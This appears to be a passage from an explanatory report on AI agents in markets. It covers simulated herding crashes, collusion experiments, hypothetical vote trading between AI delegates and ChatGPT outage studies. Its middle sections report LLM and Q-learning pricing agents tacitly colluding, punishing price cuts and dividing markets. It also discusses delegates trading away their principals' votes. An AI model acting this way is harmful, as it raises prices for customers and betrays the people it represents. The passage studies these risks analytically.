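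The agents then received eight comments each round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower one. Tracking error rose with the share of AI agents, reaching five to seven times its level in the market with only random traders. With neutral comments, every order by the three models had pushed the price in the right direction. With misleading comments, 68% of orders by Gemini did so, 54% of those by Haiku, and 42% of those by Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

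This could happen without the agents copying one another. The commentary had the same role as the shared white signal in the altered trading game. Using models from several companies might not have helped, because they would all have read the same comments, but Ross and colleagues did not test a mixed market.

The commentary was more extreme than real news, which is rarely unanimous for 100 rounds and doesn't usually specify which estimate to trade on. The experiment shows how bad the effect can be when no agent has an independent source.

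### One false headline and four hundred agents

Wang and Saxena first measured how models react to news, then used the responses to build a simulated market. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares and varied the recent price change, whether the position was losing money, and whether an unsourced headline reported an investigation into the company's accounts. After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

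The models differed more when only the price changed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought a share when its price had just fallen, but sometimes sold at a loss.

Wang and Saxena also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold in response to a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. The models differed on a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. DeepSeek nearly always sold, while Luna nearly always held and asked for confirmation. Gemini sold 96% of the time when the message referred to "the President", but only 28% of the time when it named Barack Obama, as the original did, and in that case it often identified the hoax. Gemini had apparently remembered the old hoax rather than judged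 the claim, which would not help it with a new one.

The simulated market ran for an hour and had one asset, worth $100. Each AI agent held 300 shares and decided every four minutes what to do, using the probabilities from the first stage. Other traders, who knew the true value, bought more shares the further the price fell below it. Without AI agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, it lowered the price by at least 5% in every run, whichever model they used, and the average low was about 9.5% below the true value. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners had lost about 5% of their holdings by selling cheaply.

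Much of the price drop was due to how quickly the agents sold. The 400 agents sold their combined 120,000 shares within about four minutes. When a seller unconnected to them sold the same number over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%.

The agents could also worsen a fall that began elsewhere. A larger sale, sized to resemble the 2010 flash crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The price fell 10.8% with Gemini agents, and Luna agents made no difference because they did not react to prices. With a mix of the three, the fall was 12.8%, smaller than with DeepSeek alone. Mixing did not protect the market from the headline, because all three kinds of agent sold in response to it, and 400 mixed agents crashed the market every time.

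### Halts, loss limits and stop-loss orders

American exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the last five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this rule, with a 5% band, to 300 simulations of the false headline with 200 or 400 agents, and it never paused trading. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the band moved down with it. In the larger crash, the rule paused trading about twice per run and reduced the fall to 12.9%, from 17.3% without it.

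They then tested controls on the agents' orders. An automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without waiting for a model to respond. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its position, and comes with a cap on the number of shares it can hold. A source check stops agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

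| Controls | False headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the halt and the loss limit prevented the crash after the headline and stopped the agents from deepening the other two falls. The source check worked only against the headline, because in the other cases the agents were reacting to prices. It could also fail if a second outlet repeated the first. When the check missed half of the 400 agents, 88% of headline runs still crashed.

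A loss limit has to halt the agent's trading rather than sell its shares. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents stop-loss orders at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' orders, and those sales triggered still more. Stop-loss orders that are sensible for one investor can be dangerous when thousands of delegates set them at the same level.

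The halt sometimes triggered when nothing was wrong, because the agents' own trades could move the price enough to trigger it. These false halts occurred 0.6 times per calm hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. A less sensitive halt reduced these interruptions and still contained the crashes. The controls also helped after true bad news. When the asset's value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With both controls, the price ended very close to the new value.

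That last result depends on the other traders knowing the new value immediately and continuing to buy. In a real market, those traders might be as uncertain as the agents. The simulation also applies each control to every agent, but real delegates would be spread across brokerages with different rules.

### How much the results depend on the market's design

Ross and colleagues assume that the price changes by a constant δ times the average net order. If every agent orders λ shares for each dollar of the gap, each round closes a fraction δλ of it. With λ at 1.5 and δ at 0.2, the gap shrinks by 30% a round. Raising δ to 1 makes the price overshoot by half the original gap, and above about 1.33 each overshoot is larger than the last until the agents run out of cash or shares. Larger orders therefore improve tracking only if the assumed δ is small enough, and agents that stabilize a market with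 a low δ could destabilize one where δ is higher.

In Wang and Saxena's market, the other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below its true value. The smaller sale supplies 200 shares a second, so the price should settle about $2.50 below value, and in the simulation it does almost exactly that. With 200 DeepSeek agents, doubling the number of these other traders cut the share of headline runs that crashed from 93% to zero, but 400 agents still caused a crash every time. The simulation can show that selling whole positions within a few minutes is dangerous, but not how many real accounts it would take to cause a crash.

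Wang and Saxena estimate that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep, and note that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, while the average Robinhood agent account holds about $1,500 in total. It would take about 30,000 accounts, a fifth of Robinhood's agent accounts, to hold as much of the stock as the simulated agents do, and each would need its entire balance in that stock.

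When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, only 13% of headline runs with 400 agents crashed, but 97% of those with 600 agents still did. Giving the agents five investor profiles, such as a retiree and a day trader, cut crashes to 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents but did not prevent them with 400. The trend-following profile also created a new problem by making Luna agents sell into falling markets.

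Ross and colleagues ran each market only three or five times, which is enough to detect a fivefold increase in error but not to estimate the chance of a rare crash. An outcome that occurs in a quarter of markets has a 42% chance of not appearing in three runs. Wang and Saxena's 50 runs per setting are better for estimating such chances, but most of them repeat one set of assumptions with different random noise.

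Markets in which every agent uses the same model also leave out the way different models react to one another. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed 15 models in a laboratory market where six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. Higher forecasts raised the price. With an interest rate of 5% and an average dividend of 3, the price in each period was

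price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts the asset's true value of 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared mistake produces a price close to the mistaken forecast. When all six agents used the same model, some models kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles in which it stayed above 300.

Markets with a mix of models were less predictable. With the same mix, the price could settle near 60 in one run and bubble repeatedly in another, even when only a minority of the agents used models that formed bubbles on their own. Advanced models that had kept to the true value among copies of themselves began to follow the trend when others did. This could raise their profits, but it also made the price more volatile.

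None of these experiments measures how personal delegates behave when real customers give them different goals, amounts of money and degrees of authority. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI trading agents, found mixed evidence on herding. Economists have standard ways to measure herding from trading records, but no study in the review had applied them to AI agents in a live market.

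## Evidence on collusion between algorithms

In the simulated markets above, AI traders acted alike because they shared a model or a source. In tacit collusion, each participant passes up a profitable move because of how the others would respond, which helps keep prices or profits high. The participants don't need to exchange messages, as long as each can see what the others did last time.

### Two sellers and a punishment

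Most of the pricing experiments below use nearly the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products to 100 customers in each period. A unit costs $1 to make, and each customer buys from one seller or neither. A seller that raises its price loses some customers but keeps those who prefer its product.

The competitive price is $1.47. When both sellers charge it, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge $1.92.

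| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41.17 | $20.04 |

If the sellers met only once, A would gain $7.42 by undercutting B's price of $1.92. If they meet repeatedly, both can follow a rule of charging $1.92 unless one undercuts the other, in which case both charge $1.47 in the next period and then return to $1.92. Under this rule, undercutting earns A an extra $7.42 now but loses it $11.46 in the next period, so A will keep its price high if it values a dollar next period at more than about 65 cents today. The threat is credible because a seller that expects its rival to charge $1.47 can do no better than to charge $1.47 too.

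### Learning to punish by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can discover such rules by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a value for each of 15 possible prices in each of the 225 situations that the last period's two prices could create. After every period, it updated one entry:

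new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest values.

Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but they still earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring, depending on the learning settings. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and this punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to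 the future, as the theory predicts. Adding sellers also reduced it, from 85% of the maximum with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

The main doubt about this result comes from how slowly the programs learned. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 periods to settle, although prices began to rise much sooner. Settling would take more than 2,000 years if prices changed daily, or about 19 months if they changed every minute, and few businesses would let a program experiment for so long.

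### German petrol stations

Real pricing software may learn in other ways, and Germany's petrol market offers some evidence of its effects. The software became widely available to stations there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing patterns. Because stations that chose the software might have raised their margins anyway, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate its effect.

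Margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. These percentages are not the published estimates and indicate only the rough scale.

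The comparison with local monopolies is the most informative part, because if the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations with no nearby rival should have benefited too. The pattern fits weaker competition between algorithms, but the data do not show whether the algorithms learned to punish price cuts or kept prices high in some other way.

### Pricing agents that need no training

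Language models don't need the long training period because they already have general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

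Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. In the first, they told agents not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents charged more than the competitive price with either version. With the second, they averaged about $1.69. With the first, they charged considerably more, sometimes above $1.92, and earned close to the maximum joint profit.

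Telling agents with the second version that early profits were better than late ones barely changed the average price, although it should have weakened collusion by making future punishment matter less. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future at all may have made the agents think about it more, and these agents' plans did discuss price wars more often.

The researchers also reran periods after replacing an agent's notes with one sentence. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the agent's price by about 4 cents on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The agents' concern about price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices.

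In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model. Its average price was $1.79, a little more than two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. Its profit was $27.19, a little under halfway between the profits at those two prices.

The wording of instructions also affected repeated auctions between two GPT-4 agents. Both agents valued the item equally and the winner paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to almost the full value. Agents reminded that lower winning bids bring higher profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. A provider that writes default instructions for many delegates could therefore weaken competition among them without intending to.

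### Testing whether anyone punishes

High prices could also come from agents that misread their market. As evidence that agents punish price cuts, Fish and colleagues showed that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's last price. But a seller concerned only with its current profit would also match part of a rival's price cut (29% to 44% of it in this market). Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore copied running markets, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with the original. They counted a response as punishment if it was larger than such a seller's would be and if the forced cut was unprofitable.

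Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Another model was told to consider only the current period, so punishment would have served no purpose, yet its prices showed the same link to its rival's last price that Fish and colleagues had treated as a sign of punishment. That link is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

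In Tran and Yu's study, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Its average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference within the margin of error. Fish and colleagues' runs, which were longer, imply a ratio of 1.22, and two of Tran and Yu's sessions had not yet settled. The studies thus disagree more about how often models in general enforce high prices than about GPT-5.2's profits.

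Tran and Yu then trained a very small model on the pricing game, sometimes against a rival that copied its last price and sometimes against one that kept undercutting it. In both cases, two copies of the trained model usually charged about twice their cost and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. An investigator who saw only the prices could not have told which training the models had received, although they had learned different strategies. Models trained against the price-copying rival had learned not to undercut, but did not respond when another seller undercut them. Models trained against the undercutting rival had learned to match its cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable.

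### Different rivals and more rivals

A provider's customers might all use the same model, but real competitors often differ in their goals, data and software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these features among agents that ran mostly on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1.

| Competing sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
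| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data and type of algorithm all weakened the effect. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. Customers may therefore gain little protection when some choose a cheaper model and others a more expensive one. Keppo and colleagues measured prices and did not test for punishment, so some of the high prices could have the innocent explanations that Tran and Yu describe.

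Prices can stay above the competitive level even with five sellers. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found this in a market where five GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of setting prices. According to the study, the market would have reached the competitive outcome within six rounds if every agent had maximized its current profit. That makes confusion a less likely explanation for the high prices, but it doesn't show that the agents would have punished a rival who produced more.

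Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them, as agents that could sell several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

Letting agents talk has had mixed effects on collusion. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models colluded by communicating. In Tran and Yu's trading market, agents running on a small model proposed acting together in about four fifths of their messages, but none threatened traders who deviated, and none responded when one did.

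### How trading algorithms can hold back

Traders collude by trading less on what they know. Suppose two traders learn that an asset is worth $3 more than the market expects. Every share they buy pushes the price up, so each wants the other to buy less. In the version of this market that Tran and Yu use, ignoring random orders from others, two competing traders raise the price by $2. If they maximize their joint profit, they raise it by only $1.50, and each earns 12.5% more. The price then reflects half of what they know instead of two thirds.

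Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning traders can reach collusive outcomes in two ways. One is by learning to punish aggressive trading. The algorithms trade cautiously if the last price moved only moderately in response to news, but if it moved sharply, which suggests that someone traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while. This works only if the price is a good guide to what other informed traders did, so there must be little random trading and many investors who ignore short-term news.

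The other is a shared learning bias that requires no strategy, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose a large order earns either $60 or −$40 with equal chance, for an average of $10, while a small order reliably earns $8. An algorithm whose first large order loses $40 gives large orders a low estimate and stops placing them, so it never corrects the estimate. If the first one earns $60, the algorithm keeps placing large orders and soon learns their true average. Because only the low estimates persist, the algorithms tend to become too cautious. When all the traders do, they all earn more.

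In Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion through either learned punishment or over-pruning made prices less informative and shares harder to trade without moving the price. Both kinds were stronger when there were fewer informed traders. More random trading weakened the first kind but strengthened the second.

Brown (2025) objected in an opinion piece, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, that collusion means a secret agreement, which the algorithms did not have. Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense either, because it involves no punishment. The label affects which laws apply, but the loss of information in prices is the same either way.

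A more serious objection is that over-pruning depends on the learning rule. Tran and Yu reproduced it with their own Q-learning traders, which moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel even though neither responded to the other. Short-sighted traders, for which future punishment did not matter, held back even more. The bias disappeared when the algorithms could also learn from orders they had not placed.

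The language models that Tran and Yu prompted to trade did not behave like a cartel. None punished a rival unless told to, and they earned no more than competing traders would. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

### Why small investors' delegates are unlikely to collude

A trader can collude only if its own orders move the price. An account with $1,500, the average for Robinhood's agents, can buy 30 shares at $50, too few to move a large company's share price. Its owner gains nothing if the delegate holds back, and other traders would not notice if it stopped holding back. In Dou and colleagues' model, small retail traders are among the investors who ignore short-term news, so they cannot join the collusion.

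Larger groups also make breaking ranks more tempting. In Tran and Yu's market, if N traders share the joint profit equally, one who breaks ranks for a single round can earn this many times its share:

(N + 1)² / 4N

With two traders, this is 12.5% more than its share. With ten, it is about three times its share.

The incentives change if one provider's model controls many accounts. Robinhood's agent accounts together hold enough money to move a small company's share price if they all traded its shares. A provider that trained its model to maximize its customers' combined profit would reward it for trading cautiously in such shares. The accounts would then act as one large trader, and they would not need punishment to sustain collusion because there would be no separate traders to deviate from it. This is an inference from the theory, and none of these studies observed it.

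Small investors seem more likely to be the victims of collusion. They may trade at less accurate prices when large firms' algorithms hold back. Others may also exploit weaknesses in their AI delegates. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the same biases in AI shopping agents.

### Vote trading between delegates

The closest parallel in voting is vote trading, in which two voters each support a proposal they would otherwise oppose. Suppose a town has three districts of equal size. A new road would be worth $5,000 to district A and cost B and C $3,000 each. A new hall would be worth $5,000 to B and cost A and C $3,000 each. If each district votes only for proposals that benefit it, both lose by two to one. If the delegates for A and B trade votes, both pass. A and B each gain $2,000, but C loses $6,000, so the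 town is $2,000 worse off.

Vote trading can be beneficial. If the road and the hall were each worth $8,000 to the district that wanted it, the same trade would leave the town $4,000 better off. It would also let A and B show how strongly they felt, which they cannot do with a yes-or-no vote. But trading votes on a question of fact loses information. A delegate that trades away its vote on the flood barrier to win a swimming pool no longer contributes its principal's judgement of which barrier will hold.

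Delegates could trade votes tacitly if votes recur and they can see one another's ballots. A's delegate could support B's projects until B's delegate stopped supporting A's, much like the sellers who punish undercutting. This is most plausible in a small organisation with public votes. In a large election with secret ballots, a delegate can't check whether another returned its support, and one vote is seldom worth trading for.

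Bloc voting could work on a larger scale. Suppose delegates for 51% of voters agree to cast all their ballots for whatever most of those voters want. A little over half of that group, or about 26% of the electorate, could then decide the result. A provider could create such a bloc through a setting in its model, without the delegates having to bargain.

The evidence on whether AI delegates would do any of this is very thin. The collusion experiments above involve prices, production, bids and trades, not votes. The earlier ballot experiments collected each model's vote separately, so the models could not make deals. The agents that divided up product markets come closest, since each left part of the market to another, but they had no principals whose votes they could trade away.

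Researchers could adapt Tran and Yu's test to a series of public votes. They would run a copy of the series, force one delegate to stop voting with the others, and see whether the others changed their later votes. Delegates that had voted together only because they shared a model or a preference should keep voting as before, while delegates enforcing a bargain should retaliate.

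## What ChatGPT outages show about retail trading

When OpenAI's servers fail without warning, all ChatGPT users lose access at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Economists have used these outages as natural experiments, comparing trading during an outage with trading in the same shares at the same time of day on earlier days, when ChatGPT was working. Unlike the simulated markets, this method shows how real investors behave with their own money.

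Suppose ChatGPT goes down from 1 p.m. to 2 p.m. on a Thursday. If small investors trade less in that hour than they did in the same hour on the previous five trading days, some of them were probably relying on ChatGPT. If their trades also become less similar, ChatGPT had probably been making them more similar. The comparison is reliable only if the earlier days were otherwise similar, so a panic or a major announcement on one of them can distort the result.

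### Twenty-one outages and 2,340 stocks

Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines 21 full outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. They lasted between 16 minutes and a whole trading day, averaging 101 minutes. The final sample covers 2,340 stocks that small investors trade actively, in five-minute intervals. The study identifies retail trades by their prices, because American brokers often send small investors' orders to dealers who fill them off the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the best public price.

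| Measure | With ChatGPT | During outages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | | | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | | | −6.3% |
| Price movement explained by one common factor, whole market | 17.0% | 11.4% | −5.6 points |
| Price movement explained by one common factor, within industries | 20.8% | 14.1% | −6.7 points |
| Effect of a trade on the price | | | −15% |
| Company-specific volatility | | | −12.1% |
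| Industry-level volatility | | | −20.6% |
| Market-level volatility | | | −27.5% |

The common factor is the single pattern of rises and falls that best tracks all the shares. The more of their movement it explains, the more closely the shares move together.

From these results, He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer". It gives many people similar signals, so their mistakes no longer cancel out and instead move the prices of many shares at once. Holding shares in many companies protects investors against a mistake about one company, but not against one that moves the whole market. The study calls this AI-induced herding, though the investors' trades are correlated because they receive similar signals, not because they copy each other.

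OpenAI's incident reports gave causes for 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and database failures, and none had an obvious link to share prices. But one of these causes, a power failure at a cloud company's data centre, could also have disrupted other services that investors use.

### Why the shared selling looks like overreaction

Investors who trade alike might all be responding correctly to the same news, as Ross and colleagues' simulated traders did when their information was accurate. To tell this from overreaction, He looked at how prices moved afterwards. The price should fall and stay down if sellers have learned something true, but recover if they have overreacted.

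When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling preceded slightly lower prices over the next 5 to 15 minutes and higher prices over the next three to five days. During outages, this pattern weakened or reversed. In the study, the pattern was concentrated in selling that could not be predicted from earlier orders and recent price changes, so the ordinary rewards for supplying shares to a busy market are a less likely explanation. The pattern was also weaker for companies with more recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more material to draw on.

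During outages, small investors also bet more strongly against overnight price moves, buying shares that had fallen and selling those that had risen. ChatGPT may normally draw people away from such trades, which help steady prices.

The statistical support for overreaction is weak. In the main test, the differences between selling with and without ChatGPT are at best significant at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large up to one time in ten. The five-day difference is not significant even at that level. When He repeated the test with each outage dated a day early, the five-day estimate was larger than for the real outages. The strongest support comes from the unpredicted part of selling, for which the three-day difference is significant at the 1% level.

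The paper's text reports no significant outage effect on buying, but its table shows one that is statistically stronger than any of the main selling results. Heavy buying during outages preceded lower returns over the next three days than heavy buying at other times. Taken at face value, this means that ChatGPT improved small investors' purchases, even if it made their sales worse.

### Weak points in the evidence of shared trading

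Prices reflect everyone's trades, so the best test of whether small investors act alike is their own buying and selling. ChatGPT outages had only small effects on it. Retail orders did not become significantly less one-sided. The balance between buying and selling fluctuated about 1.3% more, but that balance is less stable when there are fewer trades, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in a hundred. The common factor in retail buying and selling shrank by one percentage point within industries and did not change significantly across the market.

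One of the study's measures of disagreement, retail trading in a share minus trading in the market as a whole, has a similar problem. The measure rose during outages even though retail volume fell. It may have risen only because the rest of the market also traded less.

The large fall in the common factor for prices may come partly from the calculation. Unrelated shares will seem to move together a little by chance, especially over a short period, so he estimated this chance component by simulation and subtracted it. But an average outage has only about 20 five-minute intervals, while the comparison days, joined together, have up to 100. The subtraction removes too much in a short period, because chance adds less to a factor that is already strong than to unrelated shares.

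If the returns of 30 shares always had a correlation of 0.22 with one another, this method would, by a standard approximation, attribute about 18% of their movement to a common factor over 100 intervals but only about 14% over 20. The change in the number of intervals alone would therefore produce a fall more than half as large as the 6.7-point fall within industries. A second test in the study avoids this problem by measuring each day separately. In that test, shares also moved together less during outages, but the result is significant only at the 10% level.

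Markets were unusually volatile on some of the days the study compares with outages. It compares an outage on 20 March 2023 with four days from the previous week, just after Silicon Valley Bank had failed. For an outage from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. on 26 December 2024, the five previous trading days include 18 December, when a Federal Reserve announcement at 2 p.m. set off a fall of almost 3% in the S&P 500 index. Compared with days like these, trading during an outage would look calm even if nobody used ChatGPT. The study's checks drop outages that coincided with scheduled economic news, but they keep comparison days that had such news.

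The small number of outages matters most for the 27.5% fall in market-level volatility. All 2,340 stocks share one market, so this estimate is based on only 21 outages, however many intervals the data contain. It is also hard to see how a 5.6% drop in retail trading, which is only part of all trading, could remove more than a quarter of the market's volatility.

The fall in retail trading is more believable, though its size is uncertain. In the test that moved each outage a day earlier, the fall in volume was 43% as large as in the real outages, and the fall in the number of trades was 58% as large. Neither fall was statistically significant, but they suggest that part of the reported effect could be noise or a trend that began before ChatGPT went down.

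### The same calm market, read as a loss of information

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also found less trading, smaller price effects and lower volatility during outages. They viewed ChatGPT more favourably and attributed the calmer markets to fewer people trading on good information.

Dealers raise a price when they suspect that buyers know something, but many uninformed people buying at once can also push it up. If trades move prices less during a ChatGPT outage, the outage may have removed knowledge from the market, mistakes that many traders shared, or some of each.

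Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied trading during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. In articles from their university, Chong (*Generative AI and the stock market*) reports that total volume fell by roughly 10% of the average, while Lee (*Accounting for AI in the stock market*) reports roughly 6%. According to Chong, trading did not drop markedly until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to research trades rather than to place them. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among professional investors than among small ones.

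The evidence for better prices in the long run comes from a comparison between companies. In a 2024 version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao treated the fall in a company's trading during outages as a measure of how much its investors normally relied on AI. Share prices became more informative in the long run for companies whose investors relied on it more. Eight outages give only a rough measure of this reliance for any one company, and companies whose investors use AI heavily may differ in other ways.

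The two studies probably share many events, because He lists 11 outages in the months that Cheng, Lin and Zhao covered. Their agreement that markets were calmer is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be, and any unusual comparison days could affect both studies.

Even Cheng doubts that the benefits would survive universal use, and told Lee that they depended on relatively few people trading with ChatGPT. If nearly everyone followed one tool, there would "only be one voice in the market", and the few who knew the tool was wrong might not be able to correct the price.

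LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a broader test that Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic designed in a March 2026 paper. The test covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separates severe failures of one provider from failures of several at once. It focuses on outages that coincided with company news and continued past the market's close, and measures how share prices responded to the news. Studying simultaneous failures addresses a weakness of the ChatGPT studies, because investors can't easily switch to Claude when Claude is also down.

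### Before and after ChatGPT's launch

An outage shows what people do when they lose ChatGPT for an hour or two. To study slower changes, researchers compare markets before and after its launch on 30 November 2022. This gives them far more data, but interest rates, company profits and enthusiasm for AI shares also changed over those months. The better studies therefore check whether markets changed more where ChatGPT should have been more useful.

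Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh at the University at Buffalo scored companies by how much AI could help an ordinary reader understand their financial reports. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that retail orders became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that more people were drawing the same conclusions. Informed trading and trading costs were also lower for companies with higher scores.

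The fall in informed trading could be compatible with Cheng, Lin and Zhao's finding that there was less of it when ChatGPT was unavailable, though the two seem to conflict. Both studies infer what traders know from prices and orders, which reflect how much better informed some traders are than others. ChatGPT could narrow that gap over several months by helping more people read the same reports. During a two-hour outage, the people who stop trading could still be those who had been using it to act quickly on news.

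Xiumin Martin and co-authors measured whether investors traded in line with the mood that an AI model detected in text. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), small investors began to do so almost immediately after ChatGPT's launch, and the alignment disappeared during outages. The outages strengthen the case that ChatGPT caused the change, since the effect of something else, such as interest rates, would not stop whenever ChatGPT failed. Short sellers, who profit when prices fall, had followed the same signals long before the launch. Martin takes this as a sign that they already had AI tools, but they may have interpreted the same material well without them.

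A before-and-after comparison can also show whether the benefits fade as more people adopt the technology. In the model from *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, AI makes orders more informative but also makes traders' errors more alike, and as adoption grows, the shared errors come to outweigh the extra information. In the data, companies more exposed to ChatGPT had larger gains in price efficiency after the launch, and these gains peaked about ten and a half months later, in mid-October 2023.

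The same paper finds that prices adjusted more slowly during ChatGPT outages, based on a rise in the variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter periods. If price changes are unpredictable, the variance over ten minutes should be twice the variance over five. But if prices take time to reflect news, one rise tends to follow another, and the ten-minute variance is more than twice as large.

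The peak in October 2023 fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that shared errors caused the later decline. It also doesn't explain why He's results are so much less favorable than Cheng, Lin and Zhao's, because 14 of the 21 outages in He's sample came before the peak, when the gains should still have been growing.

### How far the findings conflict

| Study | Investors | Period after the change | What ChatGPT seems to do |
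|---|---|---|---|
| He | Small investors | Minutes to five days | Makes trading more alike and selling more prone to overreaction |
| Cheng, Lin and Zhao | All, especially active funds | Hours, then the long run | Increases informed trading and makes prices more informative |
| UB School of Management | All, especially small investors | Months | Makes orders more one-sided and narrows differences in knowledge |
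| WashU Olin | Small investors and short sellers | From the launch, and during outages | Brings small investors' trades into line with AI sentiment |
| *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* | The market as a whole | Months | Improves prices, but by less after a peak |

Most of these results can be true together. A fund manager might use ChatGPT to find an important detail in a long report, while thousands of small investors ask it whether to sell the same share. The manager's use adds information to the market, but the small investors may all make the same mistake. Prices could then overshoot for a few days and still reflect companies' prospects better over a year.

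Evidence on professional investors supports this division. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that didn't, while other types of funds gained nothing from it. A later version of the paper puts the advantage at 2–4%. The hedge funds' gains came partly from staff who knew how to use AI, which few small investors can match.

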